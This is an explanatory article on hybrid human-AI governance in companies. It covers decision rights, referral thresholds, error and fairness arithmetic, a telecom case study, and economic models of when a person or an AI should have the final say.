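# Hybrid human-AI governance in corporations

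## What sharing decisions between people and AI in a company means

Hybrid human-AI governance is the practice of dividing a company's decisions between people and artificial intelligence. A bank may have software score loan applications while an officer decides which to approve, or a retailer may let an algorithm set the day's prices but allow store managers to change them. Supporters hope that a company can gain the speed and accuracy of machines while keeping its decisions fair and open, with a person accountable for the result. The term covers everyday decisions about customers and workers as well as those made by executives and boards.

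### Where the proposal comes from

The study of corporate governance developed around a problem between two groups of people, the shareholders who own a company and the managers who run it. Managers know more about the business and may run it for their own benefit, for example by overpaying themselves or buying rivals just to make the company bigger. Economists call this an agency problem because managers are the owners' agents. Boards, audits, share-based pay and directors' legal duties all exist partly to limit it.

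AI could ease or worsen this problem. Software has no career or bonus to protect, so it could reduce self-serving management. But a company can give it a badly chosen target, and owners may find its workings harder to inspect than a manager's. *Is Artificial Intelligence a New Stakeholding Agent?* (2025), a preprint on the agency problem, makes both points and proposes a hybrid model that combines the efficiency of AI with human oversight. Companies would set up ethics committees, submit to independent audits, publish how their systems work, let people appeal decisions, and keep a person involved wherever the stakes are high.

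The preprint credits the historian Yuval Noah Harari with much of this programme, including hybrid governance, and cites his book *Nexus* (2024). *Nexus* is a history of information networks that warns of AI's power over whole societies, so it offers little help in deciding who in a company should approve a loan. The preprint doesn't settle that question either. It concedes that it has "no data to back its arguments" and that it may exaggerate how autonomous AI is. Calls for hybrid governance mostly assert that human judgment and machine efficiency will balance each other. Lenders, retailers, insurers, recruiters and ride-hailing firms have already divided real decisions between people and software. Their experience, along with related lawsuits and experiments, can be used to test that assertion.

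### Authority on paper and in practice

Suppose a supermarket chain wants 15% off a large order from a food manufacturer, and the sales representative cannot grant it alone. The regional sales director holds the decision right, which is the recognised power to make or overrule a given decision in an organisation. Economists call this right formal authority when rules or contracts set it down. Real authority is actual control over what the company decides. If the director signs whatever the pricing analyst suggests, because the analyst knows the margins and the director does not, the director has formal authority and the analyst has real authority.

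Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why the person with the formal right to decide may not control the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort to find out which project is best. If the superior learns the facts, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, so long as their interests overlap. If the superior learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate controls the outcome with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. For example, if a director has time to look into one request in five and her analyst is well informed about nine in ten, the analyst controls 72% of them (0.8 × 0.9). Overload and urgency both lower *E*. Companies tend to bring in AI where there are many cases and little time, so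 the person with formal authority will often be in the position of the uninformed superior.

The analogy between software and Aghion and Tirole's subordinate is imperfect, because the subordinate has interests of his own. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) replaces those interests with the vendor's choices. Park argues that an AI system that supplies the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even though managers still sign off on the decisions. Park gave language models 20 business scenarios with two options each and varied the circumstances. Park also compared one model before and after the training that instils its vendor's values, and found the trained version much less able to change its recommendation when the company's situation justified it. Managers who rely on such a model are responsible for advice whose limits another firm has set.

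An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps of a task with little human involvement, may also follow a company's formal rules without detecting how its staff actually make decisions. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) illustrates this with an invented manufacturer that lets an agent pre-approve discounts. The agent follows the permissions on file and may correctly block a new regional director. But it cannot detect that staff actually rely on someone with no authority in the system for these decisions, so the company would lose its way of setting prices by automating its organisation chart.

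People who want to keep control over AI often ask for a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act before a decision takes effect. A click is enough to meet this requirement, even if the person has no discretion, which is room to use their own judgment instof following a fixed rule or an AI's recommendation. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a stricter test for research organisations that also suits companies. Approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it to someone more senior. An override is a person's decision to depart from what the AI recommended or decided.

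### Four ways to share a decision

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh distinguished four forms in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the first, full delegation, the software grants or refuses the discount by itself, within limits that people set beforehand. In the second, the software sifts the requests or recommends an answer, and then the director decides. In the third, the sales representative draws up a few acceptable offers, and then the software picks the one with the best expected margin. In the fourth, joint voting, a person and the AI judge the same case, and a rule such as a majority combines their judgments.

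A company that delegates routine cases to AI usually sets a referral threshold, the level of estimated risk or uncertainty above which a case goes to a person. The threshold helps only if the system detects that something is unusual. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues, 2023) points out that online pricing algorithms failed to predict customers' behaviour when the COVID-19 pandemic abruptly changed how people travelled and shopped.

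They focus on joint voting, which they separate from the more familiar division of labour. In hiring, a company divides the labour if software reads the CVs and people hold the interviews. It votes jointly if both form a view on whether to hire the candidate. Such votes are rare, and an early experiment suggests one reason. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) put 20 English teachers into pairs and added an AI with an equal vote to each pair. Each group then ranked three student essays. A trained model produced the AI's scores, and a hidden researcher controlled when it spoke. The teachers thought the AI made the result more objective, but it remained a secondary member because it could not follow the discussion or take in the others' arguments. Conversational AI has improved enormously since, so this limitation reflects the technology of the time. The experiment still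 shows that an equal vote need not bring equal influence, which matters for any company that would give an AI a seat on its board.

### What the form does to errors

Even when the AI always goes first, the number of approvals an applicant needs depends on which applicants a person then reviews. If the person sees only those the AI passed, an applicant needs two approvals. If the person instead reviews everyone the AI refused, one approval is enough. The two arrangements produce very different mistakes, although they look alike on a flow chart.

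*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) calculates how often two human deciders approve a case, and the same calculation applies to a person and an AI. Let *p* be the chance that each decider approves a case, and assume that their errors are independent. The chance that the case is approved is *p*² if both must approve and *p*(2 − *p*) if either may. Suppose that the person and the AI each wrongly approve 10% of unqualified cases and wrongly refuse 20% of qualified ones, so that *p* is 0.1 for unqualified cases and 0.8 for qualified ones. The last row of the table below adds an arrangement in which a second person, with the same error rates, decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree.

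| Rule | Unqualified cases approved | Qualified cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| One decider alone | 10% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 1% | 36% |
| Either may approve | 19% | 4% |
| A second person breaks ties | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Which rule a company should prefer depends on how much it loses from each kind of mistake. Among 1,000 applicants, half of them qualified, the "either" rule approves 160 more qualified people than the "both" rule and 90 more unqualified ones. The "either" rule is therefore more profitable unless a bad approval loses more than about 1.8 times what a good one earns. A lender earns some interest on a good loan and may lose the whole sum on a bad one, so it will lean towards the "both" rule. That rule refuses 180 qualified applicants, compared with 20 under the "either" rule. The lender counts these refusals only as lost business, which leaves out the harm to the applicants.

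These figures assume that the person and the AI err independently. If they always erred on the same cases, every rule would let through 10% of unqualified cases and refuse 20% of qualified ones, just as a single decider would. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, requiring both approvals lets through 5.5% of unqualified cases instead of 1%, and letting either approve refuses 12% of qualified ones instead of 4%. Errors become correlated when both deciders read the same file, when the AI learned from that department's past decisions, or when the person sees the AI's answer before forming a view. Choudhary and colleagues therefore attribute the human's value to information the AI lacks. Much of this is soft information, which is hard to record as data, such as what an applicant explains in conversation. Even then, disagreement alone does not guarantee a gain. If two people guess that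 a five-metre pole measures six and eight metres, their average of seven is less accurate than the guess of six.

People may also trust machine advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared advice with the tie-breaking arrangement on ten existing datasets of over 41,000 human judgments, about matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and rearrest. Tie-breaking was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right and contradicted them, people who received its advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person breaking the tie sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and contradicted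 a correct answer, advised people kept their answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker chose the correct answer only 47% of the time. Tie-breaking still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. However, it did not beat some forms of explained advice at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which people alone scored barely above chance. The results were computed by pairing recorded judgments, so they show what the method could do, but it was not tested with busy staff in a company.

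*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people showed two biases together. They gave AI predictions too little weight, and they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. Human effort is also central to a model by the economists Athey, Bryan and Gans of whether a person or an AI should have the final say.

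Adding a person to an AI does not always improve accuracy. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) summarises, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and 0.27 in decision tasks. The combinations did usually beat people working alone. The AI in those experiments was weaker than today's, and a stronger AI is more often the better of the two, which makes the better one harder for a combination to match. A company may still have good reasons to keep the person, but it has to look partly beyond accuracy to find them.

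### Efficiency, fairness, transparency and responsibility

Efficiency here means the value of the decisions minus the costs of making them and of any delay, so neither speed nor accuracy alone is a good measure of it. In the example of 1,000 applicants, a person working alone makes 150 mistakes. Adding the AI and a tie-breaker reduces that to 66 but requires 250 extra human reviews, or about three for each mistake avoided. The arrangement is efficient if the average mistake costs more than three reviews, the resulting delay and the software combined. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, the tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, so the expense is significant.

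Fairness concerns both outcomes and procedure. One common measure of outcomes is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 35% of the women, the ratio is 0.7. Under the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 was a warning sign. The ratio doesn't account for who was qualified, so error rates by group matter too. A company could select half of each group, for a ratio of 1, and still refuse most of the qualified people in one of them. Error rates also depend on how the AI and the person share the decision. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 30% of qualified applicants from one group and 20% from everyone else, the person wrongly refuses 20% from every group, and their errors are independent. Wrongful refusals then come to 44% and 36% if both must approve, and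 to 6% and 4% if either can approve alone. Fair procedure is a separate requirement, and even an accurate system can fail every part of it. The company must apply the same standards to everyone, hear what applicants have to say, and give those it refuses a way to challenge the result.

The information people need about a decision made partly by AI depends on their role. A refused applicant needs to know that software played a part, why the company refused her, and how to contest the decision. Managers, auditors and regulators need error rates, records of overrides and access to the system's workings. Providing for one audience does little for the other. A clear letter to each refused applicant will not reveal that the system refuses one group twice as often as another, and even an excellent audit does not give an applicant grounds to contest her own refusal.

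On a view that goes back to Aristotle, a person deserves blame for a harm only if she knew or should have known what she was doing and could have done otherwise. When people and AI share decisions, there may be no one who meets both conditions. For example, an officer who signs 300 loan refusals a day on an AI's recommendation has formal authority over each one but no time to learn the facts. The engineers who built the model know how it works but never see an applicant, and the executive who bought it knows neither the model nor the cases. Philosophers call a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for blame a responsibility gap. The gap is often narrower than it looks, because people can be blamed for what they should have known, and whoever set the pace at 300 a day could have foreseen that nobody would read the files. Legal liability has separate rules, and a court can order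 the company to pay even where no individual deserves blame.

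## Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk at One New Zealand

A company can avoid approvals that nobody has time to consider by settling in advance which decisions need a person's attention and which it will leave to software. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a June 2026 briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), presents a scheme for doing this called the AI Decision Matrix. The researchers conducted 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine global companies in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and law.

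The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is low when the data clearly determine the answer, and high when people could reasonably read the same data in different ways. Risk is low when a mistake does little damage and the company can reverse it, and high when a mistake has serious financial, operational or reputational effects. The briefing also splits every decision into framing, acting and learning. Framing means defining the problem, the constraints and what would count as success. Acting covers everything from gathering information to carrying out the choice. Learning means monitoring the results, making someone accountable for them and improving the system.

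| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Rules set in advance | AI | AI, while a human process owner monitors patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | People set limits and risk tolerance | AI, while people monitor it and handle exceptions | A human risk owner |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI together | AI, while people monitor it | The people using the AI |
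| Strategic | High | High | Executives | People, with AI support | Executives |

Under the matrix, AI may act in high-risk cases if the right answer is clear and people have set firm limits. Advocates of hybrid governance are often stricter, wanting a person involved wherever the stakes are high.

### Four decisions at One New Zealand

The briefing's main example is One New Zealand (One NZ), a telecoms company that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026. One routine decision there is which customers a marketing campaign should reach. A marketer describes the audience and an agent turns the description into a database query, which has cut the time needed by 60%. The marketing team still checks the list before the campaign starts and can overrule the agent. As the team gains confidence in the results, it may give the agent more autonomy.

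Customer service is a consequential case. AI agents resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in the company's app and can, within set limits, act for customers, such as by upgrading a plan. One NZ's leaders set the company's risk tolerance for these decisions, including a rule that it must never get a customer's price wrong. The company uses this rule to decide which interactions to automate and which need a human in the loop. One NZ's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)* promises customers an "AI in use" notice whenever they deal with an agent, and a human if they ask for one.

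New Zealand's competition regulator, the Commerce Commission, prosecuted One New Zealand twice over incorrect bills when it was called Vodafone NZ. In 2014 the billing system failed to apply a $10 discount, and about 15,000 customers received misleading invoices, according to the Commission's *Vodafone fined $165k for false price representations*. In the second case, the company billed more than 29,000 customers for periods after their contracts had ended. The Commission's *Vodafone fined $350,000 for billing customers after contracts finished* (2019) found that the company relied on staff to correct many of those invoices by hand but did not ensure that they did so consistently. Because staff can also miss billing errors, passing prices to a person would not be enough to satisfy the rule.

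The exploratory example also comes from marketing, where agents draft campaign ideas and content and the team picks what suits the brand. Mistakes do little harm because people can fix them before customers see the result. The team is now developing campaigns that agents would run from start to finish, which MIT CISR treats as a shift from exploratory to strategic decisions. These campaigns are riskier largely because nobody would check each step. This makes the matrix partly circular, because a company is meant to choose human checks based on the risk, but the risk depends on the checks it already has. A company should therefore rate each decision as if no one would review it.

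The strategic decision is how to balance demand and capacity in the network, including during power cuts. Fifteen agents analyse network data, other agents combine their findings, and people choose between reliability, cost and customers' experience. The journalist Bill Bennett, in *Commerce Commission hits One NZ with $1.1 million fine*, described a related agent that summarises battery levels, site status and the expected return of power so that staff can decide where to send generators. If staff have no time to check the summary, the agent in effect makes part of the decision. One NZ says publicly that AI makes recommendations about the network and a human is always accountable. But MIT CISR also reports that the company is introducing more closed-loop automation there, in which software acts on its own readings, so a person may be accountable for actions they did not choose.

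Before One NZ deploys an agent, it names a business owner who is accountable for the agent's results and for improving it. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial records, and a finance leader placed in the AI team looked after it day to day. Naming an owner narrows the responsibility gap, because someone has agreed to answer for the agent before anything goes wrong. But the chief financial officer can only act on problems she hears about, so she depends on the finance leader for information, much as the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model depends on her subordinate. The company also tries new agents on small groups of customers and extends them once it has validated the results, which limits how many people an early fault can harm.

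There is little evidence of how well any of this works, and what exists consists of executives' accounts. The One NZ material comes from an interview with its AI chief, an earlier briefing and documents that the company approved. MIT CISR had no comparison group, so the time saved might have come from better data or from any sensible use of the same software. A question can also count as resolved when the answer was wrong. Nobody measured fairness, for example whether the agents serve customers with limited English as well as everyone else. In One NZ's *Kiwis shift from AI curiosity to scrutiny as adoption grows* (2026), a survey of 1,001 New Zealanders, 68% said that the option of speaking to a human would make them more comfortable with AI in customer service. This is a reason to offer the option, but the survey doesn't show who gets worse service without it.

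### From a matrix to a referral rule

The matrix classifies kinds of decision, but cases of the same kind can differ a great deal. Most requests for a refund are simple and a few are serious disputes. To set a referral threshold, a company needs four quantities: the AI's chance of error in the case (*p*), the reviewer's chance of error (*q*), the cost of an error (*L*) and the cost of a review (*c*). If the AI decides alone, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. If a person decides, it is *c* + *q* × *L*. The company should therefore refer the case when

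(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs $500, reviewers err 2% of the time and a review costs $8. Referring a decision to a reviewer saves money when *p*, the AI's chance of error, exceeds 2% + 8/500, or 3.6%. Each review saves $7 on average when *p* is 5% and loses $3 when it is 3%.

Risk in the matrix corresponds roughly to *L*, and ambiguity to *p*. But ambiguity also raises *q*, because a case that is hard for the AI is often hard for a person. The threshold never falls below *q*, however large *L* becomes, so high stakes alone do not justify a review by someone who is no more accurate than the AI. A reviewer who accepts whatever the AI answers has the same error rate and adds only the $8 cost. Human control of strategic decisions therefore needs another justification. When executives weigh network reliability against cost, they are choosing what the company should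 value, and there may be no correct answer against which to count errors.

In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) give a version of the rule that weights some mistakes more heavily than others. They tested it on software that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They treated a missed warm day as equivalent to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equivalent to three. With a perfect reviewer, a "safe" prediction should go to a person when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a "warm" prediction only when it exceeds 33%. A lender could likewise set separate thresholds for refusals and approvals. In one test, the software was already right on about 93% of the days selected for review, so reviewers had to be more accurate than that to improve the result.

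A company also has to estimate *p* for each case, and an AI's average accuracy is a poor guide to it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of medical records and referred the cases in which a system stated low confidence. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%, because the second's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so the share of cases needing review could be quite different in a real company.

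### Whose losses count, and who has to wait

The $500 in the refund example is the company's own loss. If a wrong decision also costs the customer $1,500, then *L* is $2,000 and the threshold falls to 2.4%. When *p* is 3%, a review prevents $20 of expected harm for $8, but only $5 of that harm would have fallen on the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will skip the review. MIT CISR's definition of high risk mentions financial, operational and reputational effects, and it is easy to leave harm to customers off such a list when that harm never affects the company.

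Fines and compensation make the company count some of that harm, but they may not be large enough to justify checking each case. In the 2019 billing case, customers overpaid by about NZ$10 each and the fine came to about NZ$12 per customer. Even if *L* is the sum of the two, about NZ$22, an NZ$8 check by a reviewer who errs 2% of the time is worthwhile only if the chance of a wrong bill is nearly 40%. For small errors repeated thousands of times, testing and repairing the billing system is better than referring invoices one by one.

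The cost of review also changes with the workload. *Queue & AI* (2026) uses the cost of delaying other tasks to calculate how reviewers' workload changes the threshold. If a backlog doubles the cost of a review to $16, the refund threshold rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. A customer whose case has a 4% chance of error would then get a human review on a quiet day but not on a busy one. This may be efficient, but it is hard to reconcile with treating like cases alike.

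Referring cases because *p* is uncertain creates a different unfairness. Two customers might both have a best estimate of 3%. The company has thousands of records of people like the first, so it can put the figure between 2.5% and 3.5%. It has few records of people like the second, perhaps recent immigrants, and the figure could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. A rule based on the best estimate leaves both cases with the AI, while a more cautious rule based on the top of the range refers only the second for review. If the cautious rule refers 60% of poorly documented customers and 10% of everyone else, and a review takes two days, the average delay is 1.2 days for poorly documented customers and 0.2 days for everyone else.

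Yu and colleagues built a strong form of this caution into their system, which assigns at least a 50% chance of error to any case unlike its training data. When they applied it to ten other river stations, it flagged every case. Such caution can protect people from bad automated decisions. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the aim of using referral to improve fairness as well as accuracy back to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018. Whether the poorly documented group benefits depends on how accurate its reviewers are compared with the system and how much harm the delay does. A company can check this by recording referral rates, delays and errors for each group, and it can reduce the delay by hiring more reviewers.

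### Letting authority change with the evidence

An AI's error rate can change after a company has placed it in the matrix. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, criticise fixed classes of autonomy for this reason and propose measuring autonomy throughout an agent's life. They distinguish authority, the decisions an agent is permitted to make, from autonomy, how independently it makes them in practice. In their simulated supply chain, greater autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. It helped firms further up the chain and hurt those closer to the customer, so more autonomy is not in itself a sign of progress.

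One NZ already adjusts authority informally when it extends an agent from a small group to more customers. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, turns such adjustments into a mathematical policy, using investment as the test case. At each step an AI recommends an action and an independently validated procedure, called the reference process, recommends another. The company carries out a weighted average of the two:

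final action = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

If the AI would put 80% of a fund in shares and the reference process would put in 40%, an α of 0.25 results in 50%. As evidence arrives, the policy uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of different market conditions, then chooses a new α by weighing the expected return against several penalties. One penalty grows with α and with a measure Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, have shifted suddenly or point to large losses. An AI cannot gain authority just by reporting more confidence. The policy also takes into account how today's choice will affect later ones.

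Dixon compared this adaptive policy with five simpler ones: a fixed α, a threshold on the AI's stated confidence, a rule based on the AI's track record, a rule that shrinks α when the evidence is weak, and one modelled on US guidance to banks about risky models. Dixon tested them all with four kinds of AI, running 100 simulations per kind. The adaptive policy scored highest with fragile, improving and high-quality AI, but the rule that shrinks α narrowly beat it with persistently poor AI. However, the score penalised giving authority to AI under uncertainty, and the adaptive policy was designed to do well on such a score. It only tied for first with the confidence threshold when the policies were ranked by return relative to volatility.

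A separate set of 500 simulations per scenario gives a plainer picture of the costs and benefits. These are the average yearly growth rates:

| Quality of the AI | Reference process alone | AI alone | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

With the fragile AI, the policy also cut the largest fall in the fund's value from 35% to 12.5%, but with the perfect AI it reduced the company's growth by 2.8 percentage points a year. The results on historical market data were less encouraging. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the AI's share of authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the return relative to volatility fell from 1.54 to −0.08. No company's staff or customers took part in any of these tests.

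Averaging suits investments but not yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. For these, a company could update *p* in the referral rule and let the AI handle more cases as its estimated error rate falls. People would still need to set *L*, forbid certain actions outright and respect legal limits on automation, so the matrix would remain useful for deciding who frames decisions, even if who acts on them changed every week. The named owner would then be answerable for both the agent and the rule that shifts authority between people and the AI.

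Such a rule depends on good evidence. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that learns when to refer cases to people but gets feedback only on the cases they review, and only after a delay. An AI that rarely refers anything will therefore produce little evidence of its mistakes. A company can correct for this by checking a random sample of the cases the AI handled alone. In the refund example, 82 checks without an error would be reasonable evidence that *p* is below 3.6%, since an AI with that error rate would have less than a 5% chance of that result. But if a group makes up 2% of customers, the company would need about 4,100 random checks to include 82 of its members. Unless the company deliberately checks more of that group's cases, those customers will be the last to get the faster service.

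## A model of when the person or the AI should have the final say

How hard reviewers choose to work may depend on how good the AI is and who has the final say, but a referral rule treats the reviewer's error rate as fixed. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modeled this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted Aghion and Tirole's model of a superior and a subordinate by replacing the superior's own investigation with an AI that investigates for the firm at no extra cost.

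### The choices and the payoffs

Suppose a purchasing manager is looking for a new supplier. One supplier would be best for the firm and another would be best for the manager, perhaps because it is easier to deal with. The payoffs are:

| Choice | Firm | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's favourite | *B* | β*b* |
| The manager's favourite | α*B* | *b* |
| No new supplier | 0 | 0 |
| A bad supplier | Large loss | Large loss |

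The numbers α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how closely the two sides agree. If α is 0.8, the manager's favourite supplier is worth 80% as much to the firm as the firm's own favourite. Bad suppliers are so costly that both sides would rather have no new supplier than pick one blindly.

At first nobody knows which supplier is which. The AI finds out with probability *E*, its capability, and otherwise recommends nothing. The manager finds out with probability *e*, her effort, which lowers her payoff by *g*(*e*). Each extra bit of effort lowers it by more than the last. The firm first gives the final say to the manager or the AI, and then the manager decides how hard to work. The one without the final say reports what it has found, and the other chooses.

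If the manager has the final say, she picks her own favourite whenever she has found it. Otherwise she accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. The expected payoffs are:

firm: *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

manager: *eb* + (1 − *e*)*E*β*b* − *g*(*e*)

If the AI has the final say, it picks the firm's favourite whenever it has found it, and the manager's findings count only when it has not:

firm: *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

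manager: *E*β*b* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

### Why effort falls as the AI improves

The manager increases her effort, *e*, until the burden of a little more, *g*′(*e*), equals the expected gain. When she has the final say, finding the facts earns her *b* instead of the *E*β*b* she could expect from relying on the AI, so she chooses the effort at which *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*β)*b*. When the AI has the final say, her findings matter only if it finds nothing, so the condition is *g*′(*e*) = (1 − *E*)*b*.

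The right-hand side of both conditions shrinks as *E* rises, so a better AI makes the manager work less under either arrangement. Unless β is 1, effort is also lower under AI authority. Athey and colleagues compare this to falling asleep at the wheel. The firm therefore faces a trade-off, because the AI chooses the option the firm wants, but giving it the final say weakens the manager's reason to look for what it might miss.

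Suppose *g*(*e*) = *e*²/2, *B* = *b* = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The manager's effort is then 1 − 0.5*E* if she has the final say and 1 − *E* if the AI has it. The firm's payoff is 0.8 − 0.4*E* + 0.5*E*² under human authority and 0.8 − 0.6*E* + 0.8*E*² under AI authority.

| AI's capability (*E*) | Effort, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Firm's payoff, human authority | Firm's payoff, AI authority |
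|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.375 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.6875 |
| 0.667 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.756 | 0.756 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.781 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

Authority should pass to the AI when *E* reaches 2/3. (A simplified condition printed in the working paper inverts the ratio of the two efforts, and here it would wrongly favour AI authority at every value of *E*.) But at *E* = 2/3, the firm would earn more with no AI at all. Under AI authority, its payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.6875 as *E* rises from 0 to 0.375, and returns to 0.8 only when *E* reaches 0.75. The payoff also falls under human authority, but by less.

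This loss depends on how hard the manager would work alone. In the example, she always finds the facts without AI, so the firm has a lot of effort to lose. If she cares half as much about the choice (*b* = 0.5), she finds them only half the time and the firm earns 0.4 without AI. Every improvement in the AI then raises the firm's payoff under both arrangements, although authority still passes at 2/3. A weak AI is therefore most likely to harm firms whose staff are already diligent.

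The threshold also depends on the model's assumption that the manager can prove what she knows, but soft information is hard to prove. If the AI had the final say and could not use her findings, she would have no reason to work under it, and the firm would earn only *E*. Authority should then pass to the AI only at 0.8.

### Why a firm might prefer a worse AI

Athey and colleagues name four types of AI, based on who should have the final say and whether the firm gains from a better or a worse system.

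| | The firm wants a better AI | The firm wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the final say | Replacement | Unreliable |
| Person has the final say | Augmentation | Antagonistic |

A replacement AI is so capable that human effort hardly matters. An augmentation AI is fairly weak, but it supports staff who want much the same as the firm and whose effort barely responds to the AI. In both cases the firm gains from any improvement in the AI.

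An unreliable AI suits a firm whose staff have aims quite different from its own, but whose effort is still useful when the AI finds nothing. The firm gives the AI the final say and deliberately keeps it less capable than it could be, so that people keep working. This arrangement is best only under particular conditions. With the effort cost used above, the firm's payoff under AI authority falls and then rises as the AI improves, so the firm should use either the best AI available or none.

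An antagonistic AI motivates people by making recommendations they dislike. Suppose *E* is 0.4 and the manager has the final say. With an accurate AI, her effort is 0.8 and the firm earns 0.72. Now suppose half of the AI's recommendations are for a supplier worth 0.8 to the firm but only 0.1 to her. She works harder to avoid relying on it, so her effort rises to 0.88 and the firm earns 0.747. That is still less than the 0.8 the firm would earn by switching the AI off.

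All of this assumes that the firm loses the effort people save. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, instead let workers spend that effort on more projects. In their model, a better AI raises the combined output of people and AI as long as workers judge its capability correctly. If they overrate it, they cut their effort per project too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly. The remedy for overrating is to tell workers how good the AI is, which seems more sensible than making the AI worse.

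Firms can also pay for effort, for example by tying loan officers' bonuses to repayment, but the 2020 model doesn't include pay. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on why such incentives become more expensive as AI gets more reliable. AI tools tend to fail rarely and unpredictably, so a reviewer has to make many checks to find one error. Suppose she values the effort of each check at $2 and earns a bonus only for errors she catches. The bonus must be at least $200 per error if the AI errs once in 100 cases, and at least $2,000 if it errs once in 1,000.

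### When the two sides want different things

Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, studies preferences rather than effort. In the model, a company sees an algorithm's prediction and then either acts on it or leaves the decision to an employee who also has private information. Leaving it to the employee is strictly better only if her information could lead her to either decision and the company would agree with her in both cases if it knew what she knows.

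Suppose that a supplier who delivers on time is worth $40,000 to the company and one who delivers late costs it $60,000. The company should approve any supplier with more than a 60% chance of being on time. The manager has to deal with the complaints about late deliveries, so she insists on 80%. If the AI puts the chance at 70%, the company can approve the supplier without her and expect to earn $10,000. But suppose she has information that would move the estimate to 50% or 90%, with equal probability. She would refuse in the first case and approve in the second, just as the company would, and the expected gain would rise to $15,000. If her information could only move the estimate to 65% or 75%, she would refuse either way and the company would earn nothing, so it would do better to decide without her.

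Withholding the AI can also be best. Suppose everyone knows that 70% of suppliers deliver on time, and that the manager's information would again move this to 50% or 90%. Without AI, the company leaves the decisions to her and earns $15,000 per supplier. Suppose it then buys an AI that puts a third of suppliers in a group with a 50% chance of being on time and the rest in a group with an 80% chance. The company approves the second group itself and earns $20,000 on each. In the first group, even favorable information from the manager raises the chance only to 79%, just below her standard, so she refuses them all. The average gain across all suppliers falls to about $13,300. If she used the company's 60% standard instead, the average gain with the AI would rise to about $16,000.

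Xu concludes that always requiring a human in the loop, or always providing the most accurate algorithm, can make some decisions worse. Xu cites the European Union's requirement that people oversee high-risk AI as an example of the first rule, although people can oversee a system without deciding every case. The results show that losses are possible whenever the employee's preferences differ from the company's and her information is imperfect, but they don't show how common such losses are.

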